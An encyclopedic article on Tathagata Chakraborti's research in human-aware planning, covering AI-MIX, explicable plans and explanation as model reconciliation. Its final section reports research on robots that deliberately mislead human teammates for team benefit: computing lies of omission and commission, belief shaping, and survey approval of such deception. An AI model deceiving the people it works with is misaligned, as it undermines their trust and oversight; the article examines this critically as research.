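# Tathagata Chakraborti: from human-aware planning at Arizona State to IBM Research

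## Career outline, doctoral training and honors

Tathagata Chakraborti is a computer scientist who works on automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. He specializes in human-aware planning, which studies how a robot or software agent should choose its actions when a person shares the building, works on the same task, or watches and forms expectations. He received his PhD from Arizona State University in 2018 under Subbarao Kambhampati and then joined IBM Research.

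Chakraborti began publishing in 2011, before he came to Arizona. The online bibliography *Tathagata Chakraborti* lists three papers from that year, two on planning the trajectory of a robot arm and one on controlling remote robots with EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Papers on face modelling and digital filter design followed in 2012 and 2013. He entered the doctoral program in 2013, according to the 2016 ASU News profile *Improving robot-human collaboration with the help of IBM*. In it, Kambhampati called his publication record "unusually impressive" for someone fresh from undergraduate study. He published a journal article on brain signals in 2014, and two years later he still hoped to use EEG tests to learn how people respond to robotic teammates. The bibliography lists at least 87 papers up to 2025.

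### What a planner works with

Suppose a robot is in one room of a damaged building, a medkit is in another, and a casualty is in a hallway. The robot can move between adjoining spaces, pick up the medkit and treat the casualty. Each action has preconditions, effects and a cost. For example, the robot must be in the same room as the medkit to pick it up, and afterwards the robot holds it. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that ends with the casualty treated, in which each action's preconditions hold when the robot takes it.

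Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati give the standard definition of a planning model in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*. A model is a tuple M = ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is the domain, I is the starting state and G is the goal. The domain D = ⟨F, A⟩ consists of a finite set F of facts that can be true or false and a finite set A of actions. The cost C(π, M) of a plan π is the sum of its action costs if the plan reaches G from I, and infinity if it does not. The optimal plan is the one with the lowest cost. Because the cost depends on M as well as on π, a route through a corridor can be optimal in one model and have infinite cost in another whose map shows the corridor blocked. Much of Chakraborti's later work builds on such differences between models.

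### The Yochan lab

Kambhampati's group at Arizona State is called Yochan, the Sanskrit word for "plan". According to his CV (Kambhampati, 2024), he has been on the university's faculty since 1991 and was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence from 2016 to 2018. His students tested their algorithms on a small collection of robots, which ASU News listed as Kramer, a one-armed mobile industrial robot; Newman, which has two arms and a programmable face on a display; Sprinkles, an office helper that recognizes speech and faces; and the Clone Troopers, a fleet of small humanoids. Equipment grants from the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Office helped pay for the robots.

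Those two offices also funded much of the research. Chakraborti thanks both of them and Google in *Planning with Humans in the Loop*, a 2015 summary of his doctoral work. Kambhampati and Talamadupula (2015) also acknowledge the National Science Foundation in *Human-in-the-Loop Planning & Decision Support*.

Kartik Talamadupula, who co-presented that tutorial, completed his PhD under Kambhampati in December 2014 and went to IBM. His *Planning Challenges in Human-Robot Teaming* (2014) deals with people and robots who work toward common goals. The robots in Chakraborti's early work mostly have their own goals, and he describes them in *Planning for Symbiotic Action* (2016) as "colleagues rather than teammates". A hotel or security robot, for example, has its own tasks and no commitments to the people it passes, but its plans still have to fit around theirs.

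### AI-MIX: a planner as critic

In one of his first projects at Arizona State, people made the plans and software checked them for problems. *AI-MIX* (Manikonda, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2014) planned sightseeing tours using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site where workers do small tasks for small sums. A requester describes what she wants from a day in New York, workers propose activities, and an automated planner checks the proposals as they come in.

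The planner could not have written the tour itself, because its model contained only general actions such as "visit", "lunch" and "shop", and no information about which restaurants are good. It could still detect gaps. The software tagged the parts of speech in a worker's free text, took the verbs as candidate actions and the nouns as places, and matched them against the model using a handmade list of synonyms. If a worker suggested exploring a museum, the software matched "explore" to "visit", whose preconditions covered how to get there, the entrance fee and the visiting hours. It then posted each precondition on a shared page as a to-do item for other workers. It also flagged activities that exceeded the requester's limits on time or money.

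Manikonda and colleagues tested three versions on Mechanical Turk, paying workers 20 cents a task. A bare version took free text and gave no feedback, a checking version covered only cost and duration, and the full version added the to-do items. More than 150 workers responded, but the analysis covers only 35. The full version drew 39 responses and the checking version 28. The planner posted 45 critiques, and workers fixed 7 of the flaws it identified. Workers posted 8 critiques, and nobody acted on them.

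The interface displayed both kinds of critique in the same way, so Manikonda and colleagues read the difference as a sign that workers found the planner's more useful. They acknowledged that the planner's critiques may just have been easier to answer. The difference could also be due to chance. If workers had answered human critiques at the same rate as the planner's, about one in six, all eight would still have gone unanswered roughly a quarter of the time. The full version also left more items open per task, 10.5 against 3.83, since a new suggestion could add several new demands.

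A later version could assemble the crowd's suggestions into a timetable. It translated them into logical rules (no two activities at once, dinner between certain hours) and used a solver to find a schedule that satisfied them all. In *Herding the Crowd*, Manikonda, Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) tested this with 21 graduate students. Ten contributed to tours of a city they knew, using the full system and a stripped-down one, and the other eleven voted on the two resulting plans without knowing which system had produced which. The full system won 7 to 4. One reason given for preferring it was "I don't need to think at all", while the other plan was praised for being less regimented. Eleven votes on a single pair of plans are weak evidence, because a fair coin would give the full system seven or more votes over a quarter of the time.

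RADAR, a related project, also used the planner as an adviser, but to experts instead of a crowd. Its prototype helped the chiefs of police, fire, health and transport plan a joint response to a major fire. The planner could have a far more complete model in this setting, and so offer more help.

### Sharing a building with a robot

In the other strand of the early work, the planner controls a robot while the person is busy with something else. *Planning with Resource Conflicts in Human-Robot Cohabitation*, a 2016 conference paper by Chakraborti, Zhang and colleagues, describes a search-and-rescue building with two medkits, where a human commander and a robot may both need a medkit. People expect their own plans to take priority, so the robot has to work around the commander, usually without knowing exactly what the commander intends.

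The robot first estimates the commander's goal by observing a few actions and raising the probability of goals for which those actions make sense. The likelihood of observations θ given a goal G is 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the cost of reaching G without the observed actions minus the cost of reaching it with them. If avoiding those actions would have lowered the cost of reaching G, then G probably isn't the goal. The robot next computes an optimal plan for each candidate goal and adds these up, weighted by likelihood, into a resource profile, which estimates the probability that the commander is using a given medkit at each time step.

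Finally the robot picks its own plan by solving an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables here mostly take the values 0 or 1 (do this action at this step, or don't). The program minimizes

k₁ × plan cost + k₂ × overlap with the commander's expected use − k₃ × match between the robot's needs and the medkits' expected positions.

The designer chooses the weights k₁, k₂ and k₃. Conveniently, the size of this program depends on the number of resources, not on how many people or possible goals went into the profiles.

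The robot behaves differently under different settings. In the worked example, the commander will treat someone in room 1 and will probably use medkit 1 from step 7 to step 12, while the robot has to treat someone in hall 3. With a planning horizon of twelve steps, the robot compromises and takes a longer route to fetch medkit 2. With a longer horizon, it waits thirteen steps for the commander to bring medkit 1 into the room where it is standing, then picks up the medkit and finishes in five more actions. Chakraborti and colleagues call this opportunism. If the robot can also communicate, it can negotiate. It plans to borrow medkit 1 and return it by step 10, and asks the commander to leave it alone from step 7 to step 9.

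They ran the planner on 360 simulated problems, with between 2 and 11 possible goals for the commander and between 1 and 5 observed actions. In one comparison they varied how far ahead the robot could plan:

| Planning horizon | Average plan cost | Runs with an actual conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's original optimal plan | 9.0 | 53.3% |
| 10 steps | 9.0 | 53.3% |
| 13 steps | 5.6 | 11.9% |
| 16 steps | 4.53 | 6.6% |

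With a ten-step horizon, the new planner did no better than the original plan. Longer horizons brought gains because they let the robot wait, and waiting carried no penalty. In a real rescue, thirteen idle steps might matter much more than a longer walk, and penalizing delay would reduce these gains. The longer plans were also riskier. The estimated chance that a medkit would be where the robot needed it fell from 1.0 per step at the shortest horizon to 0.25 at the longest. The simulated commander also did not react to the robot, as people usually would, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

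*Planning for Serendipity*, a 2015 conference paper by Chakraborti, Talamadupula, Kambhampati and others, describes a robot that not only stays out of the commander's way but also looks for chances to give help nobody requested. Because the commander doesn't know help is coming and cannot plan around it, Chakraborti sets out two requirements. Under "plan interruptibility", some part of the commander's predicted plan must have a more efficient replacement that involves both the commander and the robot. Under "plan preservation", the steps before that part must not change, and the world afterwards must be in the state the commander originally intended, so that the rest of the plan still works.

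An example shows why the second requirement matters. Suppose the commander plans to walk down the hall, collect a medkit from room 2, carry it to room 1 and treat someone there. A robot that meets him in the hall with the medkit saves him part of the walk, and he still arrives in room 1 equipped as he intended. But if the robot leaves the medkit in room 1 without telling him, it makes things worse, because he still walks to room 2 and doesn't find the medkit there.

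### The third model and the dissertation

In both projects, the robot has a model of its own task and an estimate of the commander's, but neither project includes the commander's view of the robot. Chakraborti identified this gap in 2015, when he asked how a robot could know that people would recognize its help as help, and how it could act as they expect and avoid unpleasant surprises.

His dissertation, *Foundations of Human-Aware Planning – A Tale of Three Models* (2018), is largely an answer. Human-aware planning takes into account what the people involved can do, intend and believe, and for Chakraborti that requires three models:

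- the agent's own planning model, written Mᴿ;
- the human task model, which is the agent's estimate of the human's own abilities, intentions and view of the task;
- the human mental model, which is the agent's estimate of what the human believes about the agent's planning model.

The case for the extra models starts from ordinary teamwork, in which each person forms a rough picture of what the other wants and can do, as Kambhampati observes in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019). To show why the mental model is needed, Chakraborti and colleagues use a disaster in which the commander's map of a building predates the damage. The robot's model includes rubble blocking a corridor, so the robot takes a detour that is optimal in that model but baffling to the commander. To anticipate that reaction, the robot needs an estimate of what the commander thinks the robot knows, because information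 about the commander's own abilities would not be enough.

The dissertation first uses the task model to produce behavior that complements the human's. It then adds the mental model, which lets an agent either choose an explicable plan (one close to what the observer expects) or keep its own plan and explain it. The last part covers how the agent can communicate through mixed-reality interfaces, which overlay computer graphics on a view of the real workspace. Earlier human-aware planners had typically used only the task model, so the dissertation's main claim to novelty is its use of the mental model.

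Kambhampati was the adviser, and the other committee members were Talamadupula, Matthias Scheutz, Hani Ben Amor and Yu Zhang. Talamadupula, Scheutz and Zhang had co-authored *Planning for Serendipity* with Chakraborti.

### Honors

Two of Chakraborti's honors come from the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS), the main conference of his field. In 2014 its People's Choice award for the best system demonstration went to AI-MIX, which attendees could use to plan tours of Portsmouth, the host city. Kambhampati credits the award to Lydia Manikonda, Chakraborti and Talamadupula. Chakraborti also reports it, as do Manikonda and colleagues.

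In 2019 the dissertation received an honorable mention in the ICAPS Best Dissertation Award, which went to Pascal Bercher for a thesis on hybrid planning. Kambhampati lists the result as "runner-up" on his CV. In the citation published by ICAPS, the awards committee, chaired by Daniel Borrajo, described human-aware planning as a "new and very promising area" and said a key aspect was that the agents reason with both a task model and a mental model of the human.

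The source for two further honors is Chakraborti's adviser, Kambhampati, rather than the organizations that gave them. Arizona State's School of Computing, Informatics, and Decision Systems Engineering named Chakraborti its outstanding PhD student in 2019, and the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* included him in "AI's 10 to Watch", its list of early-career researchers, in 2020. The same school had already given him two University Graduate Fellowship awards by 2016, according to ASU News. He also won an IBM PhD Fellowship that year.

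## Explicable plans and explanations, with Zhang, Kulkarni and Sreedharan

A plan that is optimal in a robot's model can look wrong to someone who has a different idea of the robot. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to darken a bright room and can close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may be its optimal plan, but people in the room won't see why.

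Chakraborti worked with three colleagues from the Yochan lab on both remedies from his dissertation, explicable plans (which are usually less efficient for the robot) and explanations. Yu Zhang and Anagha Kulkarni each led a paper on explicable plans, and Sarath Sreedharan shared first authorship with Chakraborti on the main papers about explanation.

### Learning what people expect

Zhang was a postdoctoral scholar at Yochan in the early stages of this research, according to Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book about the lab's work. Zhang and colleagues looked for the plan π that minimizes

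cost(π) + α × distance(π, the plan the person expects),

where α sets the importance of meeting expectations. The robot can calculate the first term but not the second, because it has no direct access to what a person believes about it. So Zhang's method skips the human mental model and learns people's reactions to plans instead.

The method assumes that people make sense of a plan by matching each action to a task. For example, a rover has to store a resource and observe two locations. A person labels each of its actions "collect", "store" or "observe", and leaves the label blank if the action seems pointless, such as driving back to where the rover just came from. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that receive a label. The researchers used labeled plans to train a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels each item in a sequence, taking neighboring items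 into account. The planner then favors plans that the model predicts will have few blanks.

They tested the method on a physical robot that built towers from light and heavy blocks. The blocks looked the same to people, but the robot could tell them apart, and lifting heavy ones had a higher cost for it, so it sometimes moved two light blocks when moving one heavy block would have seemed simpler. Thirteen people watched videos of eight problems, each solved once by an ordinary cost-optimal planner and once by the new one. The viewers judged 77.8% of the ordinary planner's actions explicable, against 97.3% of the new planner's, and on average rated the planners' comprehensibility 6.92 and 9.65 out of 10, respectively.

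The researchers had picked test problems in which the optimal plan was likely to look odd, so the gap would probably be smaller on typical problems. The training data were also narrow, because the researchers produced about 15,000 samples from only 23 problems by renaming the blocks, and the only task label was "building tower". A domain with many tasks might require people to do far more labeling.

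Kulkarni's approach starts from an explicit human mental model written by a designer. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, use it to generate the plans a person would expect, then measure how far the robot's plan is from them. They compare the plans' actions, causal links (where one action produces something the next one needs) and sequences of states. If the robot's plan contains the set of actions A and the expected plan contains B, the action distance is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is 0 when the sets match and 1 when they share no actions. People rate a sample of plans action by action, and a regression model learns to predict their ratings from the three distances.

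For a simulated self-driving car, the researchers built the mental model by asking 20 licensed drivers eight questions. All 20 wanted the car to signal before changing lanes. The order matters a great deal to other drivers, but an ordinary planner may treat signaling before and after the change as equivalent. Two questions divided the group, so the researchers left them out of the model. Ten people rated the explicable plans above the optimal ones on all 13 test problems. The explicable plan cost more in seven of the problems and the same in the other six.

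This method needs ratings from people as well as a mental model. It therefore suits places such as factories and households, where people often share clear expectations about how to do a task. Kulkarni later led work on designing environments that make explicable behavior easier. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) still uses distance but changes the priority. The robot first finds the plans closest to what the person expects, then chooses the most efficient of them.

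### Explanation as model reconciliation

When the plan a person expects is impossible or far too inefficient, the robot has to explain the plan it chose instead. Earlier planners mostly explained their plans in terms of their own models. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Zhang and Kambhampati call this a "soliloquy", which may help an expert debugging the system but not someone who pictures the task differently. They propose that an explanation should change the person's model until the plan makes sense in it. The paper, presented at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), lists Chakraborti and Sreedharan as equal contributors.

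A model reconciliation problem consists of the robot's model Mᴿ, the human mental model Mₕ and a plan π* that is optimal in Mᴿ. An explanation is a set of changes that turns Mₕ into an updated model M′. If C*(M) is the cost of the best plan in a model M, the changes must satisfy

C(π*, M′) − C*(M′) < C(π*, Mₕ) − C*(Mₕ).

This means the plan must look closer to optimal than it did before the explanation. The explanation is complete if the left-hand side is zero, because the person then can't think of a better plan. Every change must agree with Mᴿ, which rules out false explanations.

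Here is an invented example, in which a robot has to choose one of three passages:

| Passage | Real cost | Cost the person believes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 10 |
| C | 15 | 8 |

The robot prefers B, but the person expects A. If the robot corrects the cost of A alone, the person expects C, which still seems lower in cost than B. If it corrects the cost of C alone, the person still expects A. The robot has to correct both, so its shortest complete explanation contains two facts.

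Chakraborti and Sreedharan compare four kinds of explanation:

- **A plan patch explanation** covers every difference that concerns the actions in the plan. In the example it would be empty, because the robot uses only B and the person is right about B.
- **A model patch explanation** covers every difference between the models. If the person also believed that a fourth passage cost 30 when it really cost 20, the robot would mention this too, although it has no bearing on the choice.
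- **A minimally complete explanation** is the smallest set of true changes that makes the plan optimal in the person's updated model. Here it consists of the costs of A and C.
- **A minimally monotonic explanation** is the smallest set that keeps the plan optimal whatever else the person later learns about the robot's model.

The last two can differ, as the paper shows with Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this thinks the tucking step is unnecessary. Telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify the step. But if they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will expect a separate crouching step, and the robot's plan will look wrong again. A monotonic explanation avoids this with two facts: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm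 lowers it.

To find a minimally complete explanation, the algorithm represents each model as a list of statements, such as "moving requires a tucked arm". It starts from the human's mental model and tries single corrections, then pairs, then larger sets. It stops at the first model in which the robot's plan is optimal. The search for a monotonic explanation starts from the robot's model instead and looks for the largest set of differences that the robot can safely leave unmentioned.

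Both searches are slow, because every candidate model is a new planning problem and the algorithm has to find its optimal plan. Chakraborti and colleagues sped up the first search by starting with corrections that affect actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person expects. They tested the algorithms on four problems in each of three standard planning domains, creating the human mental models by deleting random preconditions and effects:

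| Domain | All differences | Facts in a minimally complete explanation | Search time | Facts in a minimally monotonic explanation | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 2–3 | 12–127 s | 3–5 | 305–1,101 s |
| Rover | 10 | 1–2 | 13–105 s | 1–2 | 2,018–3,801 s |
| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 71–100 s | 4–5 | 9–14 s |

The robot could leave out much of the information in BlocksWorld and Rover, but in Logistics it had to reveal nearly everything. Search time was a bigger obstacle, rising on one BlocksWorld problem from 18 seconds with three differences between the models to almost two hours with ten. A faster version replaced the optimality test with simpler checks but no longer guaranteed complete explanations. On two Logistics problems, it returned three facts when a complete explanation needed five.

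The method also assumes that the robot knows the person's mental model and that the person can plan as well as the robot. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, acknowledge that "there is, of course, no PDDL inside the human's head" (PDDL is the standard language for planning models). The robot works with its own estimate of that model, and if the estimate is wrong, a supposedly complete explanation may leave the person unconvinced. In the passage example, a robot that didn't know the person was mistaken about C would correct only the belief about A, and the person would then ask about C.

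*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) describes several attempts, led by Sreedharan, to relax this assumption. A 2018 method works with a set of possible mental models and can also explain a plan to several people at once. Another estimates the mental model from the alternative plan the person proposes. A third, from 2019, uses no explicit mental model and learns which facts make a given step acceptable to people, much as Zhang's method learned their labels.

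### The human study

The benchmark tests involved no people, so they did not show whether people would find these explanations natural or useful. Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Sachin Grover and Kambhampati studied this in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (2018), which appeared at the 2019 conference on Human-Robot Interaction (HRI). They used maps of a building after a disaster, where rubble had blocked some paths.

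In the first experiment, participants took the robot's role. They saw the true map, a plan and a teammate's faulty map, and marked the changes they thought the teammate needed. Each participant explained 12 plans. The researchers asked 12 participants to show that the plan was correct and optimal, and another 10 to do so with as little information as possible. The first group mostly listed every difference between the maps, while the second mostly gave minimally complete explanations. This shows that people can find such explanations when asked to be brief. It is weaker evidence that people prefer them, since the first group, which wasn't asked to be brief, mostly didn't give them.

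In the second experiment, 27 participants played the human commander. They looked at 12 maps and judged whether the robot's plan was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues report that those who asked for explanations overwhelmingly reached the right answer. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

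After a minimally complete or model patch explanation, the right answer was always "optimal", so a participant who simply trusted the robot would also have scored well. The plan patch explanations were a better test, because on some maps they showed only that the plan would work, and participants generally judged those plans correctly too.

Participants in the first experiment also agreed more readily that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added notes comparing the plan with a particular alternative route or calculating the difference in cost, which none of the four kinds of explanation includes.

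### Choosing between explaining and conforming

Up to this point the robot either picked an explicable plan or explained an optimal one. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, introduced a planner called MEGA that weighs the two against each other while it plans. They published the final version, *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, at IJCAI in 2019, again with Chakraborti and Sreedharan as equal first authors. MEGA looks for a plan π and an explanation E that together minimize

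|E| + α × (C(π, Mᴿ) − C*(Mᴿ)).

Here |E| is the number of facts in the explanation, and the bracket is the extra cost of π compared with the robot's best plan. The robot must be able to carry out π, and π must be optimal in the person's updated model.

In the passage example, the robot must explain two facts if it takes B, but it incurs no extra cost. Taking A needs no explanation, because the person already expects it, but costs 4 more than B. Explaining therefore has the lower total cost when each fact adds less than 2, which corresponds to an α above 0.5. The robot could also correct the person about A and then take C, as the person would then expect, but this requires one fact and an extra cost of 5, so it is always worse than taking A.

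In other cases a compromise is best. On the maps in the human study, the robot's optimal plans cost 5.5 on average and required explaining 2.5 facts, the balanced plans cost 8.5 and required explaining one, and the fully explicable plans cost 16 and required no explanation. With these averages, the balanced plan has the lowest total cost when explaining each fact adds between 2 and 7.5. These limits are approximate because the averages come from different sets of trials.

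Even the most explicable plan may need some explanation. In a demonstration with a Fetch robot, rubble had made the commander's expected route impossible. The robot could clear a different blocked passage and explain one change to the map, or take its optimal route through a newly opened gap and explain three changes. Earlier explicable planners could not give the explanation that the first option still required.

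MEGA inherits the slow search through models. On one robot bartender problem, even an approximate version took 19 seconds with two model differences and 93 minutes with ten. The planner does this work before it acts, though, so the person doesn't have to wait for an explanation. The same search also works for every value of α.

Participants responded to explicable plans roughly as Chakraborti and colleagues had predicted, asking for fewer explanations than they did for optimal or balanced plans. However, the study collected only 13 responses to explicable plans and 12 to balanced ones. Participants still asked for an explanation of an explicable plan almost a third of the time, and failed to ask 20–25% of the time when a plan should have looked suboptimal to them. MEGA's formula does not include the effort of checking a route on a map. Some participants asked nearly every time and others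 seldom did, so the researchers suggest learning α for each person.

Counting facts is also a crude measure of how much effort an explanation demands of the listener. A problem can have several minimally complete explanations of the same length, which the formula scores equally. According to a survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, Zahra Zahedi, working with Chakraborti, Sreedharan and others, found in 2019 that users do not regard such explanations as equal. A planner could weight facts differently, but it would first have to learn which ones people find useful.

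Sreedharan led the next step, *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019), with Chakraborti, Christian Muise and Kambhampati. It turns the whole balancing problem into a classical planning problem, which existing planners can solve much faster than a search through models could. It also accounts for what people learn by watching the robot. For example, if a robot drives through a corridor that the commander thought was blocked, it may not need to say that the corridor is clear. The same four researchers returned to the subject in *Planning with mental models* (2024), in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

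### Answering questions without a mental model

A group mainly at King's College London took a different approach, in which the person asks about a specific alternative. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) first collected 168 questions from 15 people who had watched plans in three scenarios. About 90% were contrastive questions about a particular decision ("why A rather than B?"). People most often asked why the plan included a certain action at all.

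Their system turns such a question into a constraint, adds it to the planning model and computes a new plan. The person can compare this with the original plan and ask again. In the passage example, asking "why not A?" would produce a plan with a cost of 14, and asking "why not C?" would produce one with a cost of 15. The robot would not need to estimate what the person believed. However, the person has to think of the right questions, whereas model reconciliation can address C before anyone asks.

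Krarup and colleagues describe their method as a restricted form of model reconciliation. They assume that the person and the planner largely agree about the actions, the starting state and the goal, and differ mainly in their constraints and preferences. This assumption is reasonable for an expert reviewing a schedule, but less so for a commander whose map predates the disaster. If the commander asks why the robot didn't use a blocked corridor, the planner may find no plan that uses it, but the commander wouldn't learn from that result alone that rubble is in the way.

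Other researchers have kept the idea of reconciling two models but changed how they represent them. In 2019, Stylianos Vasileiou, William Yeoh and Tran Cao Son proposed a version based on logic, in which the models need not be planning problems. Vasileiou's dissertation, which ICAPS honored in 2026, continues the work on model reconciliation.

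## The survey on when an AI agent may mislead a teammate

An agent that can correct a person's beliefs about its plans can also give that person false ones. Chakraborti and colleagues pointed out in their 2017 paper on model reconciliation that, without the rule against false explanations, the planner could deceive the person receiving them.

In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), Chakraborti and Kambhampati considered whether an agent may mislead a teammate if the team does better as a result. They presented a revised version, *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Both versions report the same survey. The later one cuts a long opening on human-AI collaboration and describes some results more cautiously, for example changing "significantly positive" to "relatively more positive". It also adds a warning about long-term damage to trust,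 but drops a caveat from the conclusion that had limited the public's apparent support for such lies to "the abstract level of the thought experiment".

### Deception without malice

A robot that estimates what a person believes, and how the person will act on it, can predict the effect of a false statement as well as a true one. It could use this ability to deceive people without malice and without misunderstanding what they want, the usual concern in research on value alignment (giving AI systems goals that match human values). Suppose a designer correctly specifies that a rescue team should search a building as fast as possible. A robot with better sensors or more computing power than its teammates may calculate that a lie would speed up the search. Chakraborti and Kambhampati therefore see this as more than a value alignment problem, and call for "a collective reckoning of the ethics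 of human-machine interactions". They add that a machine need not feel bad about lying or being lied to, which removes two of the drawbacks of deception in human teams.

The separation from value alignment is debatable. If the teammates also care about hearing the truth, a goal that counts only speed leaves out one of their values, so the designer has misspecified the goal after all. The argument is more convincing when people disagree about how much honesty matters, because then no single goal is correct.

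In the passage example, an honest robot had to correct two costs. One false statement, that B costs 5, would have had the same effect, because the person thought the other passages cost at least 6. Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe a similar case in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, a 2019 workshop paper. A robot has to photograph a swimming pool and takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks the direct ones. An honest explanation needs at least two facts about rubble, but one false statement would be enough. The robot could deny that a certain door exists, which they call a lie of omission because it removes something from the person's model, or claim that rubble blocks the door, a lie of commission, which adds something untrue.

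Lies of commission are harder to compute than true explanations, however. The robot searches only the differences between the two models to find a true explanation, so ten differences give at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. When it searches for lies, it can change any statement in either model. If each model contains 30 statements, there are up to 2⁶⁰ combinations, more than a billion billion. Lies of omission are easier to find because the robot only removes statements, but they work only for some starting beliefs.

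The workshop paper then also drops the rule that the plan must be optimal in the robot's own model. The robot could now persuade someone that a poor plan was the best available, and the method would not require the lie to benefit the team.

An explicable plan can also mislead people, even if the robot says nothing. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) raises the possibility that such plans are white lies, since they can reinforce false beliefs about the robot. One remedy it offers is to have the agent choose only among plans that are optimal in its own model.

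### The search and rescue survey

Chakraborti and Kambhampati recruited 147 people on Mechanical Turk and paid them $1 each. Participants imagined a team of two searching one floor of an earthquake-damaged building for victims. Of the participants, 49 imagined misleading a human teammate, 50 judged a robot that misled its human teammate, and 48 imagined misleading a robot.

All three groups considered the same three situations, in which limited communication made a shortcut attractive:

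- **Belief shaping:** One teammate falsely reports that an area is already explored and clear. The other then heads right, leaving the first to concentrate on the upper half of the floor.
- **White lies:** One teammate asks why the other is taking such a convoluted route. The true answer lists several piles of rubble, but it would be quicker to say, falsely, that a door is blocked.
- **Stigmergy** (influencing a teammate by changing the shared environment): One teammate needs to get through a locked door but has no key. By blocking the other's path, this teammate forces the other to use the door and follow a costlier plan.

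For each situation, participants rated on a five-point scale whether the behavior was fine given its benefit. They then rated whether it was still fine if a replay of the mission would probably reveal it to the teammate.

| Situation | First answer | If the teammate would probably find out |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shaping | Split between agreement and disagreement in all three groups | Little change |
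| White lies | Mostly agreement; about 60% in favor with a robot teammate | No longer positive, except with a robot teammate |
| Stigmergy | Ambivalent with a human teammate, more favorable when a robot did it, 60% in favor with a robot teammate | Less support, but the same order across groups |

A seventh question asked about a true but simplified explanation, that the upper part of the map has no connection between the left and right blocks. Participants learned that the explainer had not used this fact when planning. More than half of those with a human teammate still approved, and 15% objected. Approval was about 10 points higher when a robot explained itself to a human, and about 20 points higher when the listener was a robot.

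Across the survey, answers clustered on the two sides of the scale rather than in the middle. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that misleading a teammate is a difficult question whether or not a robot is involved. They also found that when the teammate being misled was human, participants generally did not distinguish between a human deceiver and a robot.

Only the 50 people who judged a robot's conduct addressed the question in the 2019 title. The 60% figures come from people who imagined misleading a robot, so they are weak evidence of whether those people would let a robot mislead them. The comparison between human and robot deceivers is also weak, because one group rated its own imagined behavior and the other rated somebody else's. With 48 people, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and a ten-point gap between two groups on a single question could easily be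 due to chance. Neither version reports a statistical test.

Both versions print the stigmergy question as "It is fine to provide this untrue information", although nobody tells the teammate anything in that situation. If participants saw this wording, some may have rated a lie that the scenario did not contain. The scenario also differs from its stated technical background, *Planning for Serendipity*, where the robot's unrequested help had to leave the rest of the commander's plan intact. In the survey, the blocked path makes the teammate's plan worse.

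The questions also presented the benefit as a fact, so participants did not have to consider that the deceiver might be wrong. In the belief-shaping case, for example, a victim could die in the "clear" area if the first teammate is delayed and the other sees no reason to look there. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues read the survey as evidence that lay users are open to deception when it is guaranteed to help the team. They then ask how anyone could guarantee that, since a robot's sensors can fail and it may overlook some factor. They suggest that people could be much more critical of a robot that lied than of one that made an honest mistake. The book does not address the ethics of lying, and the survey cannot settle that question, because most people might approve of a lie that still wrongs the person told it.

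Sarkadi, Mei and Awad cite the search and rescue study and avoid some of its weaknesses in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?* (2023). They surveyed 424 people in the United States about deception in five jobs, including lawyer and government spokesperson. They varied whether the deceiver was a human or an AI separately from whether the participant was the beneficiary, target or bystander. They also asked separate questions about moral permissibility, trust, responsibility and willingness to buy the service.

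A survey on deception needs a separate question about trust, because people can enjoy being deceived by a robot and still trust it less. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) reports an experiment in which a robot playfully tricked people while handing them something. Participants found this more pleasant and engaging than an ordinary handover, but they rated the robot less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent, and felt less safe.

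The subject of the lie matters too. According to *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, a 2024 study, people may approve of a robot's white lies about the outside world, especially if these serve a more important norm. They were much less willing to justify a robot that hid its own abilities. Model reconciliation could generate some lies of this less acceptable kind, such as a robot claiming to lack a capability it has.

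### The doctor-patient comparison

Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest that medicine is perhaps the only human setting in which people have considered white lies acceptable or even necessary. They quote the Hippocratic Decorum, an ancient text on medical conduct that recommends "concealing most things from the patient", and the nineteenth-century physician Oliver Wendell Holmes, who thought a patient should get only as much truth "as is good for him". They set aside lies doctors tell to hide mistakes. The closer parallel is the doctor who withholds bad news to protect a patient's recovery, because that doctor, like a robot with better sensors, knows more than the other party. They concede that their own position on robots is "similarly patronizing".

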